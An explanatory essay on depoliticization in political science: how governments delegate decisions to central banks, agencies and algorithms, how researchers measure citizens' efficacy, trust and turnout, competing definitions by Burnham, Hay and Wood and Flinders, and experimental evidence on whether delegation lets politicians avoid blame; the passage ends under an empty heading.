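# Depoliticization: How Delegating Decisions to Experts, Independent Bodies and Algorithms Affects Citizens

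## Delegation, technocracy and how citizens' efficacy, turnout and trust are measured

Depoliticization takes a contestable decision away from the elected politicians who would otherwise answer for it. A government can depoliticize a decision by handing it to someone else or by telling the public that there is no choice. Much depoliticization happens through delegation, in which an elected body authorises another body or system to take a class of decisions on its behalf. Thatcher, Stone Sweet and Rangoni (2022), in *Reversing delegation?*, date the great spread of delegation from the 1980s. Since then, governments have let central banks set monetary policy, regulators police markets and international organisations write trade rules, and some public authorities now also delegate decisions to software. Scholars studying the effects on citizens mostly examine whether people believe they can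 influence government, whether they vote, and whether they trust the institutions that decide.

### Principals and agents

Political scientists took their vocabulary for delegation from economics. A principal delegates a task to an agent, who acts on the principal's behalf and usually knows more about the task. The relationship is difficult because the agent may come to want different things than the principal does, and because the principal cannot see everything the agent does and has to judge by results, which also depend on luck.

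Thatcher and Stone Sweet (2002), in *Theory and Practice of Delegation to Non-Majoritarian Institutions*, use the term "agency loss" for the difference between what the agent brings about and what the principal would have preferred. Principals can reduce it in advance, by granting narrow powers, or afterwards, by monitoring the agent and overruling it, but every restriction takes away some of the expertise or firmness for which they delegated. Thatcher and Stone Sweet define an agent's "zone of discretion" as the powers it holds minus the controls that the principal keeps. This definition allows a comparison between agents as different as a central bank and a benefits office, though nobody calculates the zone as a number.

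When a parliament delegates monetary policy, it passes a law that makes low inflation the central bank's goal and gives a committee inside the bank the power to set the interest rate. Every few weeks the committee studies prices, wages and forecasts, and votes. A higher rate helps savers and hurts borrowers, as Ehrmann (2024) points out in *Trust in Central Banks*, so monetary policy is sometimes unpopular, and a government close to an election has a reason to put off a painful decision. Parliament therefore gives the finance minister no power to cancel a rate rise. She sees the rate at once but inflation only a year or two later, and even then she cannot easily tell a poor forecast from bad luck. This loss of control is deliberate. Thatcher and Stone Sweet reason that the more firmly politicians want to commit themselves to an outcome, the more power they will grant and the weaker the controls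 they will keep. The political scientist Giandomenico Majone calls the delegate at the far end of that scale a trustee, whose broad, open-ended authority can extend to governing the people who delegated it.

The benefits office has much less discretion. Parliament writes the rules for a disability payment, for example, and an official reads a claimant's medical evidence and decides whether she qualifies. Parliament delegates these decisions because no legislature could read every file. The problem of information remains, because the official knows details of each case that the minister, who sees only totals, does not. But the minister can rewrite the guidance or order an audit of past decisions, and the claimant can appeal. If the office turns away too many valid claims, the opposition can challenge the minister in parliament.

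Governments delegate to central banks to make their policy commitments credible, and to benefits offices for efficiency. According to Thatcher and Stone Sweet, politicians also delegate because they lack technical knowledge and want to avoid blame for unpopular policies.

### Ministries, agencies, supranational bodies and technocratic governments

In a broad sense, all government relies on delegation. Voters choose legislators, legislators keep ministers in office, and ministers direct officials, so the woman with the disability claim is herself a principal, several steps removed from the person who decides it. Arrangements differ in how much direct control elected politicians have over the decision.

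Politicians can override a ministry's decisions day to day, because civil servants, including those in a benefits office that is part of a ministry, work under a minister's direct control. Thatcher and Stone Sweet call independent agencies, such as telecommunications regulators and independent central banks, non-majoritarian institutions. These bodies hold specialised public authority of their own, and are neither elected by the people nor managed by elected officials. Politicians can override them only under strict conditions, if at all, and may have to change the terms of the delegation by abolishing the body, cutting its powers or adding controls. Thatcher and colleagues call this "de-delegation".

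A supranational body exercises authority over several states, so it answers to several principals, who may disagree. For example, control over the European Commission, which proposes and enforces European Union law, is divided. According to Thatcher and Stone Sweet, the European Parliament can dismiss the Commission, while member governments mostly control who joins it. When the Commission enforces competition rules, only the EU courts, or those who can revise the treaty, can reverse its decision. If a voter objects to such a decision, no politician in their country can reverse it alone.

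Technocracy means rule by people chosen for expertise rather than by election, and a technocratic government applies that idea to the cabinet. McDonnell and Valbruzzi (2014), in *Defining and classifying technocrat‐led and technocratic governments*, define a "full technocratic government" as a cabinet in which technocrats form the majority and which, unlike a caretaker government, can change the status quo. They counted six in the EU's democracies between the end of the Second World War and June 2013. Pastorella (2016), in *Technocratic Governments in Europe*, uses a stricter type that has no party politicians at all, such as the cabinet that the economist Mario Monti formed in Italy in 2011. Critics say that such a cabinet breaks the chain from voters to government. Pastorella replies that it still needs the confidence of parliament, which can vote it out. Elected politicians can therefore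 remove a technocratic cabinet more easily than the board of an independent central bank, although the cabinet has much broader powers. Pastorella concedes, however, that voters who chose a party did not expect it to hand the decisions to someone with a different political affiliation, or with none.

### Efficacy, trust and turnout

Political efficacy is a person's sense that she can make a difference in politics. Survey researchers divide it into internal efficacy, her belief that she can understand politics and take part in it, and external efficacy, her belief that government responds to people like her. The European Social Survey's *ESS Round 8 Question Design Template* (2023) contains questions on both. For internal efficacy, interviewers across Europe ask, "how confident are you in your own ability to participate in politics?" For external efficacy, they ask how much the country's political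 system "allows people like you to have a say in what the government does". Respondents choose among five answers, which for the external question run from "not at all" to "a great deal". The survey's first five rounds measured only internal efficacy, so researchers cannot use them to trace external efficacy back to the early 2000s.

Older questions ask respondents whether they agree or disagree with a statement. Understanding Society's *Questionnaire Module Main Survey*, part of a long-running study of British households, uses a statement from American election surveys that people like the respondent have no say in what the government does. Some people tend to agree with whatever they hear, and agreement here counts as low efficacy, so the wording can make the public look more resigned than it is.

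Political trust is the expectation that an institution will act well even when nobody is watching it, though this definition is not settled. According to Dodsworth and Cheeseman (2020), political scientists typically treat trust and confidence as the same thing, whereas political psychologists distinguish them and see trust as a lasting feeling. In *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025) used a short item that asked respondents to judge whether you can "trust the government to always act in the best interests of its citizens". The Eurobarometer, the European Commission's regular opinion poll, uses a cruder measure, asking people whether they tend to trust each institution, tend not to trust it or do not know. Analysts often subtract the distrusting share from the trusting share to get "net trust".

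Small choices of method change these numbers. Ehrmann describes an experiment by Siria Angino and Stefania Secola, who found that people report more trust in the European Central Bank when the question comes early in the interview, before they have thought about what the bank does. A more serious worry is that respondents may not be judging the named institution at all. Ehrmann calculates that slightly more than half of Eurobarometer respondents between 1999 and 2023 gave the same answer for the EU, the Commission, the European Parliament and the European Central Bank. Some apparent trust in the bank is therefore probably a general feeling about Europe.

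Turnout is the share of potential voters who cast a ballot. It is a behaviour, so defining it doesn't require a survey question. The difficulty is deciding who counts as a potential voter. If 1,000 adults have the right to vote, 800 of them register and 600 vote, turnout is 75 per cent of registered voters and 60 per cent of eligible ones. Official returns are better evidence than surveys, since some people who stayed at home say they voted.

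These measures can move in different directions without contradiction. A woman may trust her central bank completely while knowing that she has no control over it. A union organiser may be sure of his own political skill (high internal efficacy) but convinced that nobody in government listens (low external efficacy). He may still vote, out of duty or habit, while a contented person stays at home, so a fall in turnout does not by itself show disaffection. *Political efficacy and trust*, a report on more than thirty-five questions that American election researchers tested in 1987, found that people's answers distinguished external efficacy from trust, at least for one measure of external efficacy.

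The standard question on external efficacy concerns the political system as a whole, so a person could honestly give the same answer after her parliament had delegated an important power. And because efficacy is a belief about influence, people can feel that they have a say when they have none, or overlook influence that they do have.

### Having a say and getting good results

In *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation*, Scharpf (1998) asks why someone should be obliged to obey a collective decision that goes against her own wishes. He draws two answers from Abraham Lincoln's phrase about government by the people and for the people. Input legitimacy, or government *by* the people, rests on the decision having grown out of the preferences of the people it binds, so that they are obeying themselves. Output legitimacy, or government *for* the people, rests on the decision serving their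 common interest by solving problems that they could not solve individually, through markets or by voluntary cooperation.

For Scharpf, neither input nor output legitimacy is sufficient alone. If only input mattered, a hostile majority could do as it liked to a minority, and a unanimity rule could block every effective solution. Output legitimacy also has a negative side, which covers what governments must not do and includes constitutional rights, independent courts and the accountability of office holders to voters. Elections therefore both convey voters' preferences and restrain politicians who would otherwise serve themselves.

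An independent central bank's legitimacy rests mainly on output. Its input legitimacy is indirect, coming through the law that created it, so a bank that misses its goal for years has little else to appeal to. Survey measures match the distinction between input and output only roughly. External efficacy is close to input. Trust mixes the two in proportions that depend on the questionnaire. For example, the second item in Wuttke and colleagues' trust measure is about whether government makes quick and good decisions, which is almost purely a matter of output. A reform that made government faster could raise that score while leaving citizens with less say.

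### Three research designs

A cross-country correlation measures how closely two national figures, such as the legal protection of a country's central bank and its turnout, vary together, but it cannot show that one causes the other. Old, rich democracies may have both protected central banks and a habit of voting, for unrelated reasons. Politicians may also delegate more readily where the public already distrusts them, in which case distrust leads to delegation rather than the reverse. Statisticians can adjust for wealth or compulsory voting, but only for things that somebody has measured, and thirty or so countries are too few to adjust for many things at once. A pattern among countries also need not hold among the people inside them. Comparing individuals solves only this last problem. For example, the OECD's *Socioeconomic conditions, political agency and trust* (2026) relates people's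 sense of having a say to their trust in government, but the European Social Survey's designers regard the direction of cause between those two attitudes as unclear.

A difference-in-differences estimate compares how two groups change over time. Suppose that some countries give an outside body control over their budgets between two elections, and that similar countries do not. In invented figures, turnout falls from 75 to 68 per cent in the delegating countries and from 74 to 71 per cent in the others. The estimate is (68 − 75) − (71 − 74), or minus 4 percentage points. The subtraction removes any permanent difference between the groups and any shock that affected both equally. The result is the effect of delegation only if turnout in the two groups would otherwise have moved in parallel, which nobody can observe. Researchers check whether the groups moved together at earlier elections, which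 makes the assumption more believable but does not prove it. The design fails if something else affects turnout in the delegating countries at the same time. This is a real risk with budgets, because a state tends to accept outside control during a debt crisis, when jobs are also disappearing. The estimate also does not explain why turnout fell. The missing voters may have decided that the election offered no choice, or they may have gone abroad to find work.

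In a survey experiment, researchers randomly assign what each participant sees. Wuttke and colleagues recruited 1,201 people in the United Kingdom from an online panel and had each of them read three short descriptions of government work, on taxes, welfare claims and bail decisions. For each topic, they randomly assigned participants to read about officials doing the job, an AI system doing it with benefits, or the AI system with the same benefits and one added drawback, such as decisions that people could not properly challenge. Everyone then answered the same questions about trust, loss of control and whether the state should use more AI. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so differences in their answers must come from the descriptions, apart from chance. But the experiment measures only the effect of reading a description, and the median participant finished the whole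 survey in six and a half minutes. It cannot show whether the attitude lasts a month, whether it keeps anyone from voting, or how a claimant feels when a real system refuses her money. The AI descriptions also advertised improvements, while those with officials described current practice, so a gain in trust could come from the promise of better service, whoever provides it.

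## What depoliticization is and the forms it takes

To measure how depoliticization affects citizens, researchers must first decide which decisions count as depoliticized. Since 2001, political scientists, most of them working in Britain, have proposed a series of definitions, each wider than the last. The choice of definition affects the evidence, because a scholar who counts public indifference as part of depoliticization cannot test whether depoliticization makes people indifferent.

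### Definitions from Burnham to Wood and Flinders

In 2001 the political economist Peter Burnham described depoliticization as "placing at one remove the political character of decision-making". He was studying Tony Blair's Labour government, which had given the Bank of England control of interest rates soon after taking office in 1997. *Revisiting the theoretical foundations of depoliticisation* (Wamsley, 2025) lists the methods Burnham identified. A government could hand economic policy to independent authorities, bind itself with rules, or seek outside approval for policies it called sound. It could also tie its currency to an international system, as Britain did from 1990 to 1992 in the European Exchange Rate Mechanism, whose members kept their exchange rates within agreed limits. When interest rates had to stay high to defend the pound, ministers could say that the system required it.

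Burnham's phrase concerns the political *character* of a decision, meaning how visibly politicians are responsible for it. An interest rate rise is just as contentious when a central bank orders it. Burnham (2015), in *Depoliticisation*, therefore treats depoliticization as more than the absence of politics or the spread of quangos (public bodies that work at arm's length from ministers). He is interested in the possibility that ministers gain more control over a decision by distancing themselves from it. Britain's chancellor, for example, no longer sets the interest rate but still sets the inflation target that the Bank of England has to meet.

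Flinders and Buller (2006), in *Depoliticisation*, complained that the literature still lacked a clear definition, and divided the subject into principles, tactics and tools. A principle is a government's general commitment to keep some matter at a distance from politicians. A tactic is the method the government uses to do this, and they named three. A tool is the particular body, rule or argument it uses.

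In the institutional tactic, ministers set broad goals and leave the daily decisions to an appointed body. Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility, for example, has since 2010 produced the official forecasts of growth and borrowing that the Treasury used to make. Wamsley notes that many people regard such bodies as a check on politicians who would otherwise skew the numbers before an election.

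In the rule-based tactic, a government adopts a rule that settles decisions in advance. Labour's "golden rule" was that, over the economic cycle, the government would borrow only to invest. A minister who refused money for nurses' pay could then cite the rule, although the government itself had made the decision.

In preference-shaping, politicians persuade the public that a matter is beyond politicians' control, so that people stop asking them to act. According to Wamsley, the "Third Way" governments of the 1990s, which moved centre-left parties towards the market, claimed that global finance forced them to meet investors' expectations. Flinders and Buller separated the tactics, which made it possible to compare one fiscal rule with another, or to notice when a government uses persuasion to support a rule.

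Hay (2007), in *Why We Hate Politics*, wanted to explain why citizens of rich democracies had become disenchanted with politics, so he needed a definition that covered more than ministers' techniques. He defines politics as "the capacity for agency and deliberation in situations of genuine collective or social choice" (quoted in Leighton's review, *Why We Hate politics by Colin Hay*). Matters settled by fate or nature are not political, and Hay places them in the realm of necessity. Issues that people can affect lie in the private sphere, the public sphere of debate outside government, or the governmental sphere, where the state acts. Depoliticization moves an issue away from government and towards the realm of necessity, and politicization does the reverse.

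One of Hay's examples of politicization is the smacking of children. Smacking lies in the realm of necessity while parents think of it as simply how children are raised. It becomes a private question when a mother wonders whether to do it, a public one when campaigners argue about it, and a governmental one when parliament debates a ban. Depoliticization moves issues in the other direction. A government can hand interest rates to an independent central bank or leave pollution to the consciences of shoppers. If it says that globalisation dictates its economic policy, it moves that policy to the realm of necessity.

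Hay's scheme also covers changes that no minister planned, such as the questioning of religious taboos. *Repoliticizing Depoliticization* (2014) gives the example of the feminist claim that the personal is political, which brought into politics matters many people had thought private.

In *Rethinking depoliticisation*, Wood and Flinders (2014) used Hay's downward movements to distinguish three forms of depoliticization. Wood explains them in a short account of the article, also titled *Rethinking Depoliticisation*. In the governmental form, ministers transfer decisions to technocrats or quangos. In the societal form, journalists, campaigners and politicians stop discussing an issue, so it drops out of public debate without any formal change. In the discursive form, people talk about an issue as though nobody could do anything about it, or as though only one policy were possible. Wood observes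 that immigration may fill the newspapers, but if the only proposal under discussion is to limit it as far as possible, the debate itself has depoliticized it.

Wood and Flinders argue that interest groups, the media and ordinary people in conversation can also depoliticize issues, whereas earlier writers had concentrated on ministers. In *Depoliticisation as process, governance as practice*, Hay (2014) welcomes this kind of work but thinks it extends the earlier approach rather than challenging it.

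Some theorists use "depoliticization" more broadly, to describe a condition of whole societies. Buller, Dönmez and colleagues (2019), in *Comparing Strategies of (De)Politicisation in Europe*, call this literature "post-politics". Its theorists hold that neoliberal ideas, which favour markets and lower welfare benefits, have become so dominant that elections offer only a choice between administrators of the same programme. They disagree about whether this consensus conceals the antagonism present in every society (Chantal Mouffe), the gap between people's basic equality and their unequal treatment (Jacques Rancière), or class struggle (Slavoj Žižek). They agree that the consensus can break down, and Mouffe expects a backlash of violent nationalism or religious fundamentalism if it lasts. Their claim is hard to test. Researchers can compare countries that have delegated a power with countries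 that have not, but if every rich democracy is in the same condition, they have no unaffected one to compare with the rest.

### Delegation, privatisation, court rulings and apathy

Delegation transfers the authority to decide, while depoliticization changes who appears to answer for a decision, or whether people think there is a decision to make. The two often go together, as with central banks, but either can happen alone. For example, delegation need not depoliticize. A benefits official uses delegated power, yet the minister still answers for it in parliament. A government that gives powers to an elected regional assembly creates another place where politicians argue and voters can remove them. Leighton recalls that Gordon Brown, before he became prime minister, liked to cite the Bank of England's independence as evidence of his democratic credentials. Following Hay, Leighton objects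 that giving power away to depoliticize it is different from giving it away so that more people can deliberate.

A state that pays a contractor to run its prisons is delegating, but a government that sells a water company is not, because the new owners act for themselves and not on parliament's behalf. Hay counts the privatisations of the 1980s as depoliticization because markets replaced government. That fits if customers come to think of a water bill as a price like any other. But if they go on blaming ministers for high bills and sewage in rivers, politicians still have to answer for the water company after selling it.

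Courts contribute to depoliticization when legislators pass them questions that legislators would otherwise have to settle, or when ministers present their own policy as a legal requirement. A ruling on a contract dispute between two firms does not depoliticize anything, because no politician would have decided it. Toplišek (2019), in *Rethinking (De)Politicisation in Liberalism*, considers it a central mechanism of liberal government that elected representatives pass laws handing political responsibility to courts and arbitration bodies. A ruling can also have the opposite effect by forcing a question that political parties had avoided into national politics.

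Depoliticization is a change in how a society handles an issue, which makes it different from apathy, an attitude among citizens. Hay classes depoliticization as a "supply-side" explanation of political disengagement, one that concerns what politicians offer, rather than a "demand-side" explanation, which concerns citizens. Buller and colleagues list several demand-side explanations, including weaker community ties and the lowering of the voting age to 18, which could have reduced turnout even if ministers had never delegated anything.

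Wood blurs this separation in an essay written after the 2017 Grenfell Tower fire in London. He suggests that arm's-length bodies amount to "depoliticisation in action" if public opposition to the policies they recommend declines at the same time. This condition helps distinguish successful attempts at depoliticization from failed ones, but making it part of the definition would mean assuming much of what Hay sets out to prove, that depoliticization puts people off politics. It is safer to define depoliticization by who answers for a decision and what choices people are told they have, and then to study the public's reaction separately.

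### Four hard cases

A fiscal rule passed by a large majority has stronger democratic backing, but it can still depoliticize later decisions. Suppose that four-fifths of a parliament vote to limit the budget deficit to 1 per cent of national income. The vote is openly political, but a year later a minister closes a hundred libraries and says that the law left her no choice. She is using the rule-based tactic, and the large majority helps her because voters who oppose the limit can find hardly any party that agrees with them.

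How much such a rule depoliticizes depends on whether governments keep to it. British politicians have often broken or adjusted their own fiscal rules, as Wamsley notes, and each adjustment shows that the rule was a choice. Several scholars therefore think the rules matter mostly as a way for politicians to justify what they do by appealing to discipline and credibility. Strange (2014), in *Depoliticisation, the Management of Money and the Renewal of Social Democracy*, questions Burnham's picture of a Labour government committed to depoliticization and uses the term "discretionary constraint" instead.

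A lottery for school places depoliticizes admissions to some extent, without experts or persuasion. If 300 children apply for 200 places, the draw determines which 100 the school turns away, and no official answers for any particular refusal. People could have argued over whether to favour distance, exam results or siblings, but luck now decides, and Hay would place luck outside politics. Still, the council chose to draw lots and to fund 200 places rather than 300, and most of the politics remains as long as parents can challenge both choices. The lottery would depoliticize far more if disappointed parents came to see the shortage itself as bad luck. The same would be true if the council used an algorithm instead.

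An agency can be fully independent and still make headlines with every decision. For example, a body that decides which cancer drugs a health service will buy might regularly lead the evening news when it refuses one. Wood argues that a government may depoliticize a policy in one form while the public politicizes it in another, and he mentions IVF treatment and prostitution as examples. The questions reporters ask then matter more than the amount they write. If they want the agency's director to resign, the minister has gained some distance from the decision. If they want to know why the minister does not overrule the director, she has delegated the decision but still has to answer for it. Patrick Diamond, writing about Labour's reform of public services, points out that depoliticization in Britain operates within a political system that requires central control, which makes the minister's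 distance hard to maintain.

Politicians can depoliticize a decision without delegating it, by denying that they had a choice, as when a minister calls a spending cut unavoidable. Flinders and Buller call this preference-shaping, Hay calls it the move to necessity, and Wood and Flinders call it discursive depoliticization. But the minister may be right, since a government to which nobody will lend cannot go on borrowing. Even then, she can usually choose between cutting pensions, cutting defence and raising taxes. Whether she is depoliticizing the cut depends on the alternatives she had as well as on her words, and economists may disagree about those alternatives. Hay's own argument depends on a similar judgement, since he holds that politicians' choices at home explain depoliticization better than the global pressures they invoke.

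### Objections and replies

Critics object that delegation only moves politics elsewhere. After a parliament gives monetary policy to a central bank, unions, banks and economists still argue about interest rates, and politicians care who sits on the committee. Flinders and Buller accept the point and describe depoliticization as "arena shifting". But access differs between arenas. Any adult citizen can vote against a minister, while anyone who wants to influence a regulator usually needs time, expertise or a lawyer. The word "depoliticization" is misleading if it suggests that politics has vanished, but it is useful for asking who has lost access to decisions.

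Depoliticization can also create new conflict. In *When Democracy Fails*, Flinders and Wood argue that politicians step back from the public to preserve their ability to govern, and that the public responds by trying to close the gap, which gives politicians a further reason to step back. If they are right, repoliticization (the return of a decision to open dispute) is a normal consequence of depoliticization and does not prove that it never happened.

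Others suspect that the concept assumes a more political past. Leighton summarizes Hay's central claim as a net tendency towards depoliticization over the previous thirty years. But observers were reporting something similar long before that. Toplišek cites the Swedish sociologist Ulf Himmelstrand, who wrote in 1962 that politics was turning from ideological conflict into "a dull, technical discussion about means for promoting goals questioned by none". Later writers treat that period as the high point from which turnout fell.

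Hay anticipates part of this objection. He denies that there was ever an age of near-total participation, and he quotes Shakespeare's insults to politicians to show how old the contempt is. The definition doesn't depend on a golden age, because it only compares how a particular decision was made before and after a change. For example, the chancellor set Britain's interest rates before 1997, and the Bank of England has set them since. The claim about a net tendency towards depoliticization is weaker. On Hay's scheme, the smacking of children became more politicized while interest rates became less so, and examples of depoliticization alone cannot show which movement was larger.

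Wamsley objects that scholars have described the techniques of depoliticization in ever finer detail while neglecting the economic order it serves. He builds on Berry and Lavery, who in 2017 defined depoliticization as a tool to "embed and shore up dominant models of economic growth". In Britain, that model relies on private debt and on households owning assets such as homes. On this view, classifying a fiscal rule under "rule-based tactics" leaves out the important part, which is who gains and who loses from low public borrowing.

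Wamsley does not think the older theories fill the gap. Burnham drew on Open Marxism, which holds that a capitalist state must keep politics and economics apart, and so obscure the conflict between capital and labour. But if every capitalist state always does this, the theory cannot explain why governments made central banks independent in the 1990s rather than the 1950s, or why voters sometimes rebel. Hay relies more on ideas, especially public choice theory, which treats politicians as self-interested. Wamsley objects that this approach often cannot explain why some ideas win and others lose, and Toplišek also criticises Hay for locating ideology only in people's perceptions. Wamsley instead draws on the Italian Marxist Antonio Gramsci, and interprets the rise of populism as both a backlash against depoliticization and a symptom of a wider crisis of representation.

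In Hay's defence, he does name an ideology, neoliberalism, and Wamsley reports that Hay's 2014 article criticises Burnham for fatalism about economic crises. A definition of depoliticization also need not explain why it happens. Scholars can agree that a government has depoliticized a decision while disagreeing about whether bondholders, economists or nervous ministers were behind it, and investors' interests explain independent central banks much better than they explain arm's-length rules on IVF. The objection has more force against claims about effects. Where household debt, insecure work and independent central banks all spread in the same years, a study may attribute falling trust to delegation when economic changes caused it.

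## Delegation as a way of avoiding blame

Blame avoidance could explain why governments delegate decisions as different as interest rates and IVF treatment. Politicians avoid blame by arranging institutions so that anger at a decision falls on someone else. This only works if voters blame whoever visibly makes the decision, and researchers have tested whether they do.

### Why a politician might give power away

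In *The Politics of Blame Avoidance*, Weaver (1986) argued that politicians care more about escaping blame for unpopular actions than about winning credit for popular ones. He attributed this to voters' "negativity bias", a tendency to react more strongly to losses than to gains. Suppose a rise in interest rates brings a million savers £200 each and costs a million borrowers the same. If the borrowers are angrier than the savers are grateful, the chancellor who ordered the rise loses votes overall, and would prefer that somebody else had ordered it.

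There is some evidence of negativity bias in local politics. *Citizens' Blame of Politicians for Public Service Failure* (James, Jilke and colleagues, 2016) cites research on English councils in which voters punished incumbents for poor services more than they rewarded them for good ones. The evidence on national welfare policy is less clear. Governments often expand some benefits in the same year that they cut others, and voters seem to reward the expansions about as much as they punish the cuts. Even so, a politician may want to avoid a decision like closing a hospital, because its harms are much easier to see than its benefits.

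In Weaver's account, a politician could avoid blame by keeping the issue off the agenda, finding a scapegoat, switching to the popular side or passing the buck. The American political scientist Morris Fiorina had applied the idea of passing the buck to regulation in 1982. He assumed that voters underrate the benefits of regulation, so legislators gain by passing a law with a general aim and leaving an agency to write the rules that annoy people. They thereby "avoid or at least disguise their responsibility" (quoted in Bartling and Fischbacher, *Shifting the Blame*, 2012). The economist Roland Vaubel argued in 1986 that governments also use the International Monetary Fund to avoid blame. A government that borrows from the Fund can blame it for spending cuts, while the governments that supply the money escape the resentment they would cause by imposing the cuts themselves.

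Christopher Hood, a scholar of public administration, divides the methods of avoiding blame into presentational, agency and policy strategies. A health minister who has to close a hospital could use a presentational strategy by announcing the closure on a busy news day or arguing that larger hospitals save more lives. With an agency strategy, she would delegate the choice of hospital to an appointed board. With a policy strategy, she would adopt a procedure that leaves little to anyone's judgement, such as a formula that closes the hospital with the fewest patients. The formula resembles what Flinders and Buller call the rule-based tactic.

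### Whom people punish for an unfair decision

Bartling and Fischbacher had students in Zurich play a game in groups of four, with 20 points to share and each point worth three Swiss francs. One player, the dictator, could either give everyone 5 points or give 9 each to herself and a partner, leaving 1 each for the other two players, the receivers. She could also delegate the choice to her partner, who would gain just as much from the unfair split and could not refuse to decide. One of the receivers could then give up a point to take up to seven points from the others. The partner had no special expertise and the dictator was not short of time, so the usual reasons for delegating did not apply.

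When the dictator chose the unfair split herself, receivers punished her by taking an average of 4.27 points. When she delegated and her partner chose the unfair split, they took 3.96 points from the partner and only 1.31 from her. Delegating earned dictators the most, an average of 5.93 points, compared with 4.80 for choosing the fair split and 4.73 for choosing the unfair one. When receivers could punish, 56 per cent of dictators delegated, compared with 17 per cent when receivers could not. In a ten-round version, receivers did not learn to punish delegating dictators more, and dictators delegated more often in the later rounds.

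To explain the punishments, Bartling and Fischbacher propose that a player is responsible for the unfair split to the extent that her move made it more likely. In the main version, 17 per cent of dictators chose the unfair split directly and 56 per cent delegated. Of the partners who received the decision, 40 per cent chose the unfair split. Before anyone moved, its probability was therefore 0.17 + 0.56 × 0.40, or about 39 per cent. Delegation raised this to 40 per cent, and the partner's choice of the unfair split raised it to 100. A receiver who expected people to behave this way should hold the partner responsible for about 98 per cent of the outcome and the dictator for 2 per cent. Receivers were harsher than this on the dictator, who could have guaranteed a fair split. She bore a quarter of the points that they took from the pair.

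The same reasoning implies that delegation should not protect a dictator whose partner is certain to choose the unfair split, because her own move then determines the outcome. Hill (2015), in *Does Delegation Undermine Accountability?*, found that delegation can reduce blame even in such cases. He was concerned that players in these games might not think an unequal split was wrong, which would make taking points away a poor measure of blame. So he had participants read about a legislature that delegated policy to an agency, and asked them directly how much blame each body deserved. They blamed the legislature significantly less when it acted through an agency than when it acted directly, even if the agency had no power to change the outcome.

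Hill's result is more worrying for democracy than Bartling and Fischbacher's, because his legislature kept control of the decision and still escaped some of the blame. A government can come close to doing the same by limiting what the delegated body may consider. Wood notes that Theresa May's government set the terms of the public inquiry into the Grenfell Tower fire and largely kept the funding of social housing out of it. He suggests that the inquiry might depoliticize the funding question.

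### Blame for failing public services

James and colleagues tested the theory on a more ordinary complaint. They asked 1,000 people in England to imagine living in "Normaltown" and showed them three photographs of badly damaged streets, which the participants rated at about 9 out of 100. The researchers then randomly divided the participants into four groups. They told one group that local politicians managed the repairs, another that a unit inside the council did, and a third that a private company did. They didn't tell the fourth group who managed the repairs. Everyone then rated how much the politicians were to blame, from 0 to 100.

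Blame averaged 81 among people who read that politicians managed the repairs, 78 among those who read that a private company did, 76 among those who read that a council unit did, and 75 among those who knew nothing about the arrangements. James and colleagues conclude that politicians can shed blame by delegating to public managers but not by hiring a private company, perhaps because many English people distrust private companies in public services. The results only partly support this, because the difference between politicians and the council unit was statistically significant but the difference between the unit and the company was not.

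In *A cross-cultural replication of "citizens' blame of politicians for public service failure"*, Walker, James and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment with 3,600 people in the original setting, Hong Kong and South Korea, and found that contracting out does help politicians avoid blame. Together, the two studies suggest that delegation protects politicians somewhat, and that the earlier distinction between public and private managers was not robust.

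The protection was also small. The council unit reduced blame by about 4 points, with a margin of error from half a point to nearly 8 points, and blame was still no lower than among people who had no information. The most important factor was that politicians had not claimed to run the service. A mayor who poses with a road-mending crew therefore risks more blame than a less visible mayor.

Blame matters to politicians mainly because it loses them votes, and none of these experiments measured votes. Bertelli and Van Ryzin came closer in *Heuristics and Political Accountability in Complex Governance*, which asked 1,105 adults about blame and how they would vote, using the examples of American federal loans to small businesses and food-related inspections. People were less willing to vote for an incumbent after a failure, but the effect was weaker when they could identify an administrator responsible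 for the work. Stated voting intentions are only a rough guide to elections, in which people weigh a single failure, such as a damaged road, against everything else a government has done.

### When the delegator keeps the blame

Delegation protects a politician less when the delegate cannot plausibly be at fault. In one version of Bartling and Fischbacher's game, the dictator could delegate to a die that had a 40 per cent chance of choosing the unfair split. If it did, receivers took 2.98 points from her, compared with 4.64 when she chose the unfair split herself. Delegating spared her only about a third of the punishment, presumably because a die cannot be at fault. Ministers who have blamed software for bad decisions may get similarly little protection, unless the public thinks of the software as a decision-maker or blames the company that built it.

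People can also resent an attempt to shift blame. In *Shifting Blame?* (2018), Garofalo and Rott studied a game in which the decision maker made the decision but could have a spokesperson announce it. When there was room for shifting blame, recipients punished both people more often and more heavily for unfair decisions when the spokesperson announced them. Unlike the delegate in Bartling and Fischbacher's game, the spokesperson hadn't decided anything. A minister who sends an official to defend her policy on television may therefore do worse than one who goes herself.

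Hill's powerless agency seems to contradict this, since it could not change the outcome either. But his participants read that a legislature had delegated policy to an agency, which looks like a transfer of authority even when the agency has no real power, whereas a spokesperson only delivers a message. If this explains the difference, politicians can gain from appearing to delegate, but only as long as voters do not notice how little power the agency has.

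Voters may also blame a politician for a decision she cannot control. Suppose parliament gives an independent regulator the power to set water prices, and the law forbids the minister to overrule it. When bills rise, some voters will not know about the law, and others will say the minister should change it. James and colleagues note that citizens generally know little about how political institutions work, and in their experiment people who read nothing about who managed the repairs still blamed the politicians heavily. The minister then has to defend prices that she might have set lower. Changing the law would let her overrule the regulator, but it would also make her responsible for every later price.

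### The credit and control that politicians give up

In *Receiving Credit*, Argenton, Potters and Yang (2022) changed Bartling and Fischbacher's game so that receivers could hand out extra points instead of taking them away. American students who played online gave the dictator 3.24 points when she chose the fair split herself, but only 2.13 when she delegated and her partner chose it. That was about as many as the 2.05 they gave a partner who had done nothing while the dictator chose fairly. Receivers gave up nothing to award these points, and they also rewarded unfair players to some extent, so the experiment is a better guide to how people divide credit than to how generous voters are.

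Outside the laboratory, politicians who delegate may lose credit and still keep some blame. *Private Contracting and Citizen Attitudes Toward Local Government* reports a survey experiment in which private contracting made people less likely to connect a service with government, which lowered their opinion of how well government performed. They also blamed local government for a contractor's failures more than they praised it for a contractor's successes. A council that hires an excellent company to collect rubbish might therefore get little credit for clean streets but still receive complaints about missed collections.

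Delegating also means losing control over the outcome. In Bartling and Fischbacher's main game, 60 per cent of the partners chose the fair split, so a dictator who delegated in the hope of getting 9 points usually got 5. A politician can reduce this risk by choosing a delegate who shares her views, but the more predictable the delegate is, the easier it is for opponents to say that the decision was hers.

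### Telling blame avoidance from other motives

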